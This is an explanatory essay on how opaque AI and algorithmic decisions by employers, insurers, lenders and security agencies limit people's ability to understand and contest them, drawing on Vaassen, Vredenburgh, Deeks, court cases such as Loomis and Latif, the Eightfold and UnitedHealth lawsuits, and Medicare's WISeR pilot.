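# How opaque AI decisions by companies and governments affect people's understanding of and control over their own lives

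## What makes an institution's decision opaque, and what does a person lose by it?

Banks, employers, insurers and government agencies decide who gets a loan, a job, medical cover or a benefit. They use software for a growing part of this work, and lately artificial intelligence (AI), which finds patterns in past cases or composes text about a new one. The person the decision is about, called the decision subject, often learns little more than the result. Writers on the subject call this opacity, but they disagree about how much harm it does and how much AI has added to the opacity that bureaucracies already produced.

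In an ordinary case, a woman applies online for a car loan, and within a minute the bank emails a refusal that mentions only its lending criteria. To act on that answer, she would have to know that software scored her application, since she may otherwise assume a loan officer weighed her case, and what data the software had, which might include a stranger's unpaid debt. She would also want to know which rule or pattern counted against her and what would have changed the result, perhaps a smaller loan or a few more years in her job. Finally, she needs to know who at the bank can reverse the decision. A phone number alone is of little use, because without the other information she would have nothing to tell the person who answered.

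### Opacity as a lack of causes

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is in no position to grasp what caused its outcomes, a definition that covers most of that list. Vaassen takes the meaning of "cause" from the interventionist school in the philosophy of science, where one factor explains an outcome if changing that factor, while leaving every other cause alone, goes along with a change in the outcome or its probability. For example, weak references explain a job applicant's rejection if strong ones would have improved the applicant's chances with the rest of the application unchanged. Grasping the explanation means knowing which factor it was and how changing it affects the outcome.

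Under this definition, a decision can be transparent to someone who does not know how the software works. An applicant can learn that references matter without seeing any code, just as anyone can learn that a knob makes the radio louder without knowing the circuitry. References can matter even if the code never mentions them, because the software may have picked up a pattern from past hires that has the same effect. The definition also excludes explanations that are true but useless. Vaassen's examples are a list of the nodes that switched on inside a neural network, and the observation that the applicant got a rejection letter because they applied. The definition covers future decisions too, so a student who has not yet applied anywhere faces the same opacity if nobody can tell them which qualifications an employer's software would count.

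On this definition, opacity is a matter of degree and depends on the person. A bank's modelling team may understand a credit score well, the branch staff slightly and the applicant not at all. RTR's *Artificial Intelligence in Human Resource Management* (2025), a telephone survey by Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, gives some idea of the gap. It covered 701 firms with at least 50 employees in late 2024, and 500 of them used AI somewhere in human resources. Of those 500, 65% thought their own staff could understand the software's output well or very well from the documentation. Only 9% told job applicants about AI in recruitment, and 15% re-examined an individual case when the person affected asked. Only 172 of the 500 used AI to recruit, but even if every firm that informed applicants was among them, that is only about a quarter of the 172.

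### Why the reasons are missing

A decision can be opaque because someone keeps the reasons for it secret, because the person affected lacks the expertise to understand them, or because the model is too complex for anyone to understand. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of computing, made this distinction in 2016, and Vaassen uses a version of it.

Secrecy made dismissals opaque in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The city was the deployer, the institution that uses a system to make or inform decisions. The vendor, Mathematica Policy Research, built and owned the model. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why, as the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh recounts in *The Right to Explanation*.

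Lack of expertise is a different obstacle, and disclosure does not remove it. In a memorandum, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, reported that some of the American health insurers surveyed check their models with SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. An insurer could send a patient all of these values without helping the patient understand the decision.

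Complexity can make a decision opaque. Vaassen imagines hiring software in which a Twitter handle without digits raises an applicant's chances by 0.02%, but only for a white woman with a law degree from a foreign university. A model trained on a large body of data may contain a great many such patterns, and then even its engineers cannot say in general terms what a good application looks like.

Real cases combine these kinds of opacity: IMPACT was both proprietary and complex. The distinction still matters in practice because publication ends secrecy and a patient adviser can make up for a lack of expertise, but neither helps a person much when nobody knows the reasons for the decision.

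### Rules, scores and language models

How hard it is to recover the reasons for a decision depends a good deal on the kind of software. In the oldest kind, a programmer turns a statute or company policy into fixed rules, such as refusing anyone whose income falls below a set figure, and the computer applies them. The rules may be wrong or secret, but someone wrote them and someone can look them up. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) says that administrators at US agencies can retrace an odd result from an ordinary database query, but may be unable to reproduce the reasoning when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit.

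To build a statistical score, developers collect thousands of past cases whose outcomes they know, such as loans that customers did or did not repay. An algorithm adjusts the weight of each piece of data until the predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Each new applicant then gets a score, and the bank sets a cut-off. Anyone can work out the simplest scores by hand. Suppose that everyone starts at 500 points, gains 10 for each year in their current job, loses 40 for each missed payment, and needs 520 to get a loan. The woman who wanted the car loan has three years in her job and one missed payment on file, so she scores 490. She would get the loan if she had three more years in the job, or if she proved that the missed payment was somebody else's. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, which is a statement of the smallest change in a person's data that would have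 changed the decision.

Many current models don't allow such a sum. In the survey that Humphreys reports, the health insurers named ensemble models, which combine the predictions of many smaller models, more often than any other technique. In an ensemble, an extra year in a job may help one applicant a lot and another not at all.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are the newest kind. Their developers train them on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Staff can then give them a CV or a claim file and get back a summary, a ranking or a recommendation, with reasons in fluent prose. The model generates those reasons in the same way as any other text, so they may not describe what produced the recommendation, even though they look like the explanation the refused applicant was missing. Such models have spread quickly. Foundation models, the broad class that includes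 them, already made up 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). When RTR asked Austrian firms that ran a supplier's AI in human resources who the supplier was, ChatGPT was the most common name, at 34% of answers, while 38% were "don't know".

Any of these systems may decide a case or only advise the person who does. An automated decision is made by software with no meaningful human judgment in the individual case. Safeguards often depend on this distinction. For 2024, the Biden administration told US agencies to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. For 2025, the Trump administration asked them to flag those that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies no longer flagged 32 of them,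 including software that helps triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the software was not the principal basis for a decision.

The distinction between human and automated decisions matters less to the person affected. If an official would have let a traveller through if the risk score had not been high, then by Vaassen's test the score explains the stop, no matter who signed the form.

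### How widely institutions use AI

The fullest count of AI uses in public administration comes from the United States, where federal agencies must list theirs. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, and the number of entries rose 105% from the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings, which counts 41 agencies and starts from a higher 2024 total, puts the growth at 69% and attributes some of it to clearer reporting instructions. About half of the entries, 1,818, were in use or being trialled, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

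Many of these concern office work. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact. The Social Security Administration listed 17 that support services and benefits processing, and the Department of Justice listed 170 that support law enforcement. The true total is higher, because *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), exempts the Department of Defense and lets agencies report ordinary commercial AI products in bulk. The count also doesn't show how many people each system affects. Brookings found that for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use, agencies had left out some of the required information about safeguards (testing, monitoring and appeals).

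Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely depending on who runs the survey. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 27% reported AI in recruiting and 39% reported it somewhere in human resources, while 54% had no AI in human resources and no plans to add it in 2026. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. Another résumé company, Resume Genius, found that nearly 80% of hiring managers said they use AI, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*.

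Some of the spread probably comes from differences in what counts as use. A manager who has ChatGPT draft a job advertisement is using AI in hiring without making any applicant worse off. The Austrian survey is more helpful because RTR asked what the software did. It found that 23% of firms used AI in recruitment, and a quarter of those, or about 6% of all firms, used it to assess or pre-select applicants. Coincidentally, 6% of hiring managers in the Resume Genius survey reported that AI could advance or reject people with limited human review.

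These low figures may understate how often applicants encounter AI. Large employers receive far more applications, and in SHRM's unweighted sample, 60% of employers with at least 5,000 staff used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Use is also rising. The Weizenbaum Institute's *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* found that 62% of German companies had some AI in regular operation in 2025, up from 50% a year earlier, and that human resources was among the areas where use grew markedly.

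The insurance figures are sounder, because regulators from 16 states collected them under their legal powers to examine companies. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 84% of 93 health insurers already used AI, though this figure is higher because the regulators counted some long-established statistical methods as AI. Under prior authorisation, an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Of the 76 companies that sell individual medical plans, 52 reported using or exploring AI to approve these requests, and only nine to deny them, according to Humphreys.

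That is only partly reassuring. If software approves the easy requests and passes the rest to a reviewer, it still selects which patients the reviewer may refuse, even though it turns no one down itself. Life insurers use AI more directly, for decisions to approve or deny a policy, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators.

The figures for credit are older and less specific. The Bank of England found that 75% of UK financial firms used AI in 2024, up from 58% in 2022, and that 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption in* (2024). Those percentages cover all of finance, including fraud detection. The European Banking Authority (2025) lists the credit scoring of individuals among the uses of AI in banking. None of these sources gives the share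 of loan applications that software decides. A newer British survey closed on 31 July 2026, with results due by the end of the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

### What Josef K. lost

Writers on opacity often return to Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, though it has no computers in it. Two officers wake Josef K. on his thirtieth birthday and arrest him. Neither they nor the inspector knows the charge. K. spends a year moving through a court whose rules he never learns, and the authorities execute him on the eve of his next birthday.

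Vredenburgh finds two separate losses in K.'s case. K. could not have stayed out of trouble, because nobody can adapt to rules they do not know, and he cannot clear himself, because no one has told him the charge. A person can suffer either loss alone. A borrower who knows the scoring formula but has no one to complain to can prepare for the next application but cannot correct an error in this one. If a borrower has a right to a fresh review but does not know the formula, the error can be corrected if the reviewer happens to notice it, but the borrower still will not know how to prepare for the next application.

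The ability to prepare for a decision is connected to the ability to challenge mistakes in it. Long preparation, such as studying for a qualification, makes sense only if a person is reasonably confident that a mistake at the end will be corrected. Vredenburgh groups both abilities, along with a say in what the rules are, as "informed self-advocacy" and argues that people have a right to the explanations it requires.

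The case against opaque AI decisions is that when institutions withhold their reasons or have none to give, people prepare for the wrong things and fail to contest decisions before someone with the power and information to change them. As institutions make more decisions about work, credit and medical care this way, people have less control over their own lives.

Understanding a decision and being able to change it don't always go together. An appeal body that reviews the whole file afresh may correct an error that no one ever explained to the applicant. An applicant who gets a full, honest explanation may learn that the deciding factor was the length of her credit history, which she can do nothing about this year. Vredenburgh also holds that a bureaucracy can be opaque in much the same way as an algorithm. A loan officer who turned customers down in 1985 without giving a reason left them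 no better informed than a bank's unexplained email does now. Anyone who objects to AI in particular therefore has to show that it makes reasons harder to get, or mistakes harder to undo, than they were with that officer.

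## How do private companies keep their reasons from the people they judge?

Companies that make decisions with software have more ways to keep their reasons from customers than a loan officer had in 1985. They can leave people unaware that software scored them, or claim the scoring method as a trade secret. They can also describe the score as mere advice to an employee who decides, or give everyone they turn down a reason general enough to fit any refusal. If an outside vendor supplies the software, it may withhold the method even from the company that uses it. A loan officer who refused to explain a decision at least knew the reason, and a branch manager could have demanded to hear it.

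### Scores that applicants never hear about

People can't question a score if they don't know it exists. Few of the Austrian firms in RTR's survey told job applicants about AI in recruitment. In the United States, Eightfold AI, whose software rates job applicants for large employers, faces a lawsuit over this kind of silence.

Two job applicants sued Eightfold, an AI hiring platform, on 20 January 2026. They allege that it secretly scores applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5 (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, 2026). They also allege that it scrapes data about people from online sources, including social media profiles (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). The Bloomberg Government article names Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among Eightfold's customers. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class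 Action Over Data Use* (2026) says the software may label an applicant a "team player" or an "introvert" before any human reads the application.

One of the plaintiffs, Eric Kistler, told the New York Times that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue" (quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes*, 2026). His remark covers both losses that Vredenburgh finds in Josef K.'s case. Kistler could not correct the record if the software had picked up someone else's work history, and he would not know what to change before his next application if the history was right but the score was low for some other reason.

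The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 with credit bureaus in mind. Under the Act, a company that sells reports on people for use in hiring must let those people see their files and dispute errors. An employer must give an applicant a copy of such a report before rejecting them because of it. The applicants argue that Eightfold's scores are reports of this kind.

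Eightfold asked a federal court in California to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it only makes software, which employers use internally to analyse information that jobseekers provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The allegation about scraping matters here because adding material from outside the application would make Eightfold resemble a credit bureau more than a spreadsheet that sorts what applicants send in. Epstein Becker Green's mid-year overview, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), still treated the legal question as open.

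### Trade secrets in schools and courtrooms

People who do find out about a score may be told that the formula is a trade secret, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. American courts have tested that claim most directly in cases where a public body used a private vendor's score. The US Constitution requires the government, but not private employers, to follow due process when taking away a person's liberty or property, which can include a secure public job. Due process normally means telling people the reasons and giving them a chance to respond.

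In Washington, D.C., secrecy made it hard for teachers to check suspected mistakes in their ratings under a system called IMPACT. For some teachers, half the rating came from a "value-added" score. A statistical model predicted how their pupils would do in a test, largely from earlier results, and the score was based on the difference between the predicted and actual results. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher with good classroom reviews, lost her job in 2011 over a low score. She suspected that staff at another school had inflated her pupils' earlier results, which would have made a normal year look like a decline, but she couldn't work out how much this would have lowered her score. District law excluded the evaluation method from union bargaining, so teachers could mainly dispute whether a school had followed the rating procedure. The dispute never led to a court ruling that teachers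 were entitled to see the model.

Houston's school district bought its teachers' value-added scores from SAS, a software company that refused to reveal its formula to the teachers or the district. The district therefore ended teachers' employment partly based on scores that none of its staff could check. It also admitted that the scores could contain mistakes and that it would not promptly correct them, because changing one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which could change every other teacher's score.

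In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He rejected their separate claim that the scores were too irrational for a government to use. He did not order the vendor, SAS, to disclose anything. If a public body's secret formula is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the trade secret alone. In a settlement later that year, the district agreed to stop dismissing teachers over scores that no one could verify. The ruling came before any trial and binds no other court, but it shows that a court can protect people from a secret score without making the vendor publish its formula.

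A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had been less demanding in a case about a prison sentence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, would not disclose how the tool weighed a defendant's answers. Loomis argued that this secrecy prevented him from challenging the accuracy of his scores.

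In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court disagreed. It held that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as long as the score does not determine the sentence. It also required the reports judges receive to carry written warnings, including one that the company had invoked trade secrecy. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

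Checking the inputs helps much less than the Wisconsin court suggested. The woman who wanted a car loan could confirm that her file shows one missed payment, but not whether it lowered her score by 40 points or 400, or whether the formula counted it twice. The decision in *Loomis* makes more sense if the score had little influence, but a defendant can't easily dispute that without knowing how the score works or how much weight the judge gave it.

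### Scores that only advise, and reasons that fit anyone

UnitedHealth Group, a large American health insurer, makes a similar argument about nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how much nursing or rehabilitation a patient will need after a hospital stay. The tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million other patients, according to Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. The estates of two patients had just sued the company. Both men had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people.

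The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to set the day it would stop paying, overriding patients' doctors, and that the tool was wrong 90% of the time. They base that figure on the share of appeals that patients won. Since by their own account hardly anyone appealed, the figure doesn't establish the error rate for all refusals. The company replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, but as a guide to help it tell families and care providers what help a patient may need.

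The reasons UnitedHealth gave the two men, as the plaintiffs describe them, would fit almost any refusal. Gene Lokken, who was 91, had broken a leg and an ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility in July 2022, saying that more days there were unnecessary and that he could be discharged safely. Dale Tetzloff, who was 74, had had a stroke, and UnitedHealth stopped paying, saying that he was ready for discharge. These reasons restate the decision without giving the finding behind it, such as how far the patient could walk or whether anyone was at home to help, so a family would not know what evidence to bring to an appeal. The bank that turned down a car loan by citing its "lending criteria" also left out the finding behind its decision.

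The court record so far establishes less than either side claims. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on what UnitedHealth must hand over, cites a 2024 Senate investigation. It found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and that firm's tool, nH Predict. That timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the rise could also have come from naviHealth's staff and policies. The court accepted the company's evidence that naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, which leaves skilled nursing facilities. The judge expressly left for later whether the tool decides coverage there.

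The court dismissed most of the plaintiffs' original claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. They are now essentially suing over a broken promise. UnitedHealth wrote in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, but the plaintiffs say that software made them. On 9 March 2026, the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ordered the company to produce records that bear on this promise, some going back to 2017. They include documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, what the company's internal AI review board thought of it, and what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also name the people who took part in decisions to end coverage for 300 patients. It had told the court that thousands of staff were involved in total.

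The order also covers evaluation, pay and discipline records for the staff who recommend how long care should last. By Vaassen's test, a forecast used only as a guide still causes refusals if a longer forecast would have led doctors to approve more days. The staff records may be the most revealing, because if the company marked down employees who departed from the forecast, that would be strong evidence that they rarely felt free to do so.

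UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines. The judge excluded them because they were not relevant to the contract claims, and did not rule that they were trade secrets. Because the surviving claims are about who made the decisions, the plaintiffs can get evidence on that question but not the tool's formula.

Disclosure through a lawsuit is also slow. UnitedHealth's deadline to produce tens of thousands of documents moved from 30 March to 29 April, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, the court allowed more time in its *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). Later that month, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for evidence and for deciding whether the suit can go ahead on behalf of all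 affected patients. By then, almost four years had passed since UnitedHealth stopped paying for Lokken's care, and nearly three since his death.

### How Medicare's reviews moved to private vendors

Government agencies in all fifty US states also use private vendors' tools to aid or replace human decision-making, according to *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), a report by the American privacy group EPIC. In January 2026, the federal government launched a large pilot of this kind called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction).

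WISeR applies to Original Medicare, which the government runs itself and where doctors have seldom needed permission before treating someone. In six states, doctors now need permission for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, to be sure Medicare will pay. Wasteful spending is a serious reason for the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), to try this. The agency's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, and an evaluation of an earlier permission scheme, for routine ambulance trips, that found no harm to patients' care.

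GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, describes how WISeR works. A doctor sends a request with the medical records, and one of six technology companies reviews it with the help of AI. If the company approves, Medicare will generally pay the bill. If it refuses and the doctor treats the patient anyway, the contractor that processes Medicare's bills will deny the claim. A doctor can skip the request, but then the same company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR is a rule that CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect, though CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance.

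The companies earn money from refusals. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company receives a share of Medicare's average regional spending on a service for each request it properly refuses. The share can reach 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. If a procedure costs Medicare $10,000 on average, the company could earn up to $2,000 for refusing a request, before CMS's discount, and nothing for approving it.

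CMS has tried to limit this temptation. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company receives only one payment per patient for each service, and it gets nothing if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the programme. But a company loses its fee for a wrong refusal only if somebody challenges it or CMS catches it. EFF found in a reporting guide that CMS released that poor scores for accuracy and speed reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. That would be at most $200 in the example above.

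EFF obtained the guide by suing CMS under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2026. In September it published about 1,000 pages of records, which show that two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. CMS expects an answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS has since required Virtix, which handles Washington state, to submit a plan for meeting the deadlines.

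In Ohio, the vendor Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A patient it refused later in the year could have had the same condition as one it approved in January, and neither would have been able to find out why the decisions differed.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more pages of records in October. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in these records that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. The Arizona vendor had sent no decision letters. Virtix had sent doctors blank or incomplete letters,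 and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals. A blank letter gives a doctor no reasons, and this kind of opacity doesn't require AI. The New Jersey and Arizona vendors blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most or all of the problems.

These records are good evidence of delay and disorder, but weaker evidence that AI refused people care they needed. Hanson points out that the letters don't show what happened to individual patients. Doctors in Ohio complained that patients had waited weeks in pain, and 16 hospitals in Washington state reported waits of four to eight weeks for approval alone, but neither group was a random sample. Texas looks better, with about 62% of requests approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. On those figures, physicians don't simply confirm what the software suggests,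 though the first pass still delays many requests that are later approved.

EFF had asked for any tests of the software's accuracy or bias, but its page on the lawsuit still describes the training data and the workings of the algorithms as largely a mystery. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to records that an agency holds, with an exemption for trade secrets, but it generally doesn't cover files that only a contractor holds. If CMS had built the software, a patient could at least have asked the government for it. EFF can get the contracts, the payment rules and the angry letters, but it still can't learn from them why anyone's injection was refused.

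### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have three main arguments for keeping their methods secret. People who know the rules can cheat, rivals who see a formula can copy it without paying for the research, and the data behind a model often belong to other people. Each argument justifies some secrecy, but usually less than companies maintain.

Cheating is a problem when people can easily fake what the software measures. If a lender announced that applicants with a landline repay more reliably, people would install landlines, and landlines would stop predicting repayment. Disclosure would hurt fraud detection most, since knowing which billing patterns trigger an inquiry helps dishonest claimants far more than honest ones. The case for secrecy is much weaker for missed payments or years in a job, because a borrower who improves on those measures has become a better risk. It is weaker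 still for WISeR, where Medicare already publishes its coverage criteria and secrecy protects only how a company's software applies them.

The argument that secrecy protects a company's investment mainly concerns rivals. A vendor that publishes its source code may well lose its advantage over them. But telling one applicant that he was rejected for two missed payments reveals very little, although a competitor who collected thousands of such explanations might be able to reconstruct part of the model. Privacy is a strong reason not to release six million patients' records, but it doesn't justify keeping Lokken's family from seeing the facts about him that counted against him.

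Companies can also disclose a method in confidence to a judge, a regulator or an auditor, which addresses most of the worry about copying and cheating. Courts routinely order litigants' experts to keep commercial secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Union's highest court held that a company claiming a trade secret must let a court or authority weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the judges ruled on COMPAS although nobody had examined its formula for them. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and had got few answers.

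Confidential review also has limits. CMS can audit WISeR's vendors, but it wrote to Virtix after doctors had complained about blank letters, a fault they could see for themselves. A regulator that relies on complaints will hear about fewer errors when the people affected don't know enough to recognise them. An auditor's private approval also would not have told Wysocki what to do differently in the classroom. She needed to know what had lowered her score, and the city could not tell her without the vendor's help.

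## How do classified government systems decide about people who may not see the reasons?

Wysocki, the Washington teacher, knew that she had a rating and which office had issued it. Security agencies can withhold even that from the people they decide about, and an official who reveals classified reasons may be committing a crime. These agencies help decide who boards a plane, who keeps a visa and whom officers question at a border. They made such decisions in secret long before they had AI, so the effects of secrecy should be separated from any that AI has added.

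### Secret processes and models that officials can't explain

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, uses the term "double black box" for an AI system inside a secret government process. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) writes that classification hides the process from the public, while the model's complexity hides its reasoning even from the officials who rely on it. Someone knows the reason for an ordinary secret decision, and a judge may be able to read it in private, but if a model's score led to the decision, the file may contain only the score.

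Deeks writes mostly about military and intelligence work, such as software that picks out possible targets in drone footage. In these areas, the public depends on a few insiders to check the government. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from the book, explains why AI makes it harder for those insiders to do so.

Government lawyers are the first check on classified AI systems, because courts see so few of these operations. A lawyer can ask an official which facts mattered, but can't question a model in the same way. It is also hard to trace the data a contractor used to train a model, which makes it hard to tell whether an agency collected some of it without a required warrant. Lawyers and officials already misunderstand simpler technology. Intelligence officials once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and described them inaccurately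 to the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance.

Members of Congress mostly learn about classified programmes from the agencies that run them. If they don't know that an intelligence report relied on AI, they won't know to ask whether the AI was wrong. Even a briefing may not help much, because numerous officials freely admitted in interviews with the staff of a national commission that they didn't understand the basic concepts of AI.

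Courts have to wait for someone to sue, and people are unlikely to sue over a score whose very existence is secret. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, and few know enough about the technology to do otherwise.

*White House Inspection* (2026) points out that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US agencies, answer to the heads of the agencies they investigate, can lose their jobs and have no power to enforce their findings. They also don't always get the records they need. In 2015 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, told senators that he had just received redacted records for a review of the FBI's use of a bulk telephone-records law, according to The Intercept's *Justice Department Watchdog Fears Redaction Creep Will Obstruct Oversight* (2015). To investigate an AI system, an inspector would also need the training data, the version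 in use on the day of the decision and the vendor's test results.

Deeks expects leaks to become a weaker check too. One likely reason is that an analyst can see what is wrong in a colleague's dishonest memo and report it, but may not notice when a score is bad.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, largely accepts this account of the problem but doubts some of the proposed solutions. Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national-security AI as it regulates covert action. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports on a March 2026 lecture in which Deeks suggested that the president sign off on such uses. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) objects that a covert action is a single event that officials can report, while an AI system may run all day and produce many results, so Congress would have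 to decide which ones it wanted to hear about. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that Congress approve government systems before agencies deploy them, which would avoid that difficulty but tell legislators little about how a system later behaves.

Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain the agencies that buy from them, and would rather require more disclosure. In October 2024 the Biden administration told security agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year, but did not require them to publish the lists. Patel suggests publishing unclassified summaries. The surveillance court's opinions are a good precedent. The government has released them with redactions, and the public has learned a fair amount from them about programmes that were once entirely hidden.

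The problem is older than AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces it back to 1887 and argues that each time new technology forces agencies to become more sophisticated, courts and Congress understand them less. America's terrorist watchlists show that government decisions can be highly secret even without a complicated model.

### The No Fly List

The FBI runs the Terrorist Screening Center, which keeps the US government's main terrorist watchlist. Other agencies nominate people, and the centre generally accepts a name if there is "reasonable suspicion" that the person is a known or suspected terrorist. The No Fly List is a smaller list of people whom the centre suspects of posing one of four kinds of threat, such as an attack on an aircraft or a US embassy. Reasonable suspicion is also what a police officer needs to stop someone briefly in the street. It requires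 specific facts but is a low standard. Lawyers for people on the list have pointed out that it allows the government to list someone who probably isn't dangerous.

Judge Anna Brown described the consequences in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a decision of the federal district court in Oregon. Ayman Latif, a Marine Corps veteran, could not board his flight home from Egypt in April 2010. He missed the medical evaluations for his disability benefits, which fell from $899 a month to nothing. Raymond Knaeble, an Army veteran, was stuck in Colombia and lost a job offer because he couldn't fly home for a medical examination. He eventually spent 12 days travelling to the U.S. border through Panama and Mexico.

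Latif, Knaeble and 11 other US citizens complained through the government's redress programme, DHS TRIP, and each got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. If a traveller then went to court, the government would show its file to the judge but not to the traveller. Like the families of the UnitedHealth patients, these travellers had to guess what evidence might help them.

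Brown had a striking example of what can go wrong. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. The government took her off it soon afterwards but revoked her visa, and did not discover the original mistake until 2013. She could have done little to correct an error on a form she had never seen. (Software that checks nominations for inconsistencies might have caught it, so automation would not necessarily have made her situation worse.)

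Brown ruled that the redress procedure was "wholly ineffective" and violated due process. The government had to tell the travellers whether they were on the list and give them enough of the reasons to let them respond. It could do so by providing an unclassified summary or by showing the secret material to a lawyer with security clearance. It could withhold more in particular cases if a court could review that choice.

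In response, the government told several of the travellers that they weren't on the list and wrote a new procedure in 2015. An American who can't board a flight can now ask whether they are on the list, and if so, ask for the criterion used to put them there and possibly a summary of the evidence. The traveller can reply in writing. The head of the Transportation Security Administration then makes the final decision, which a court can review.

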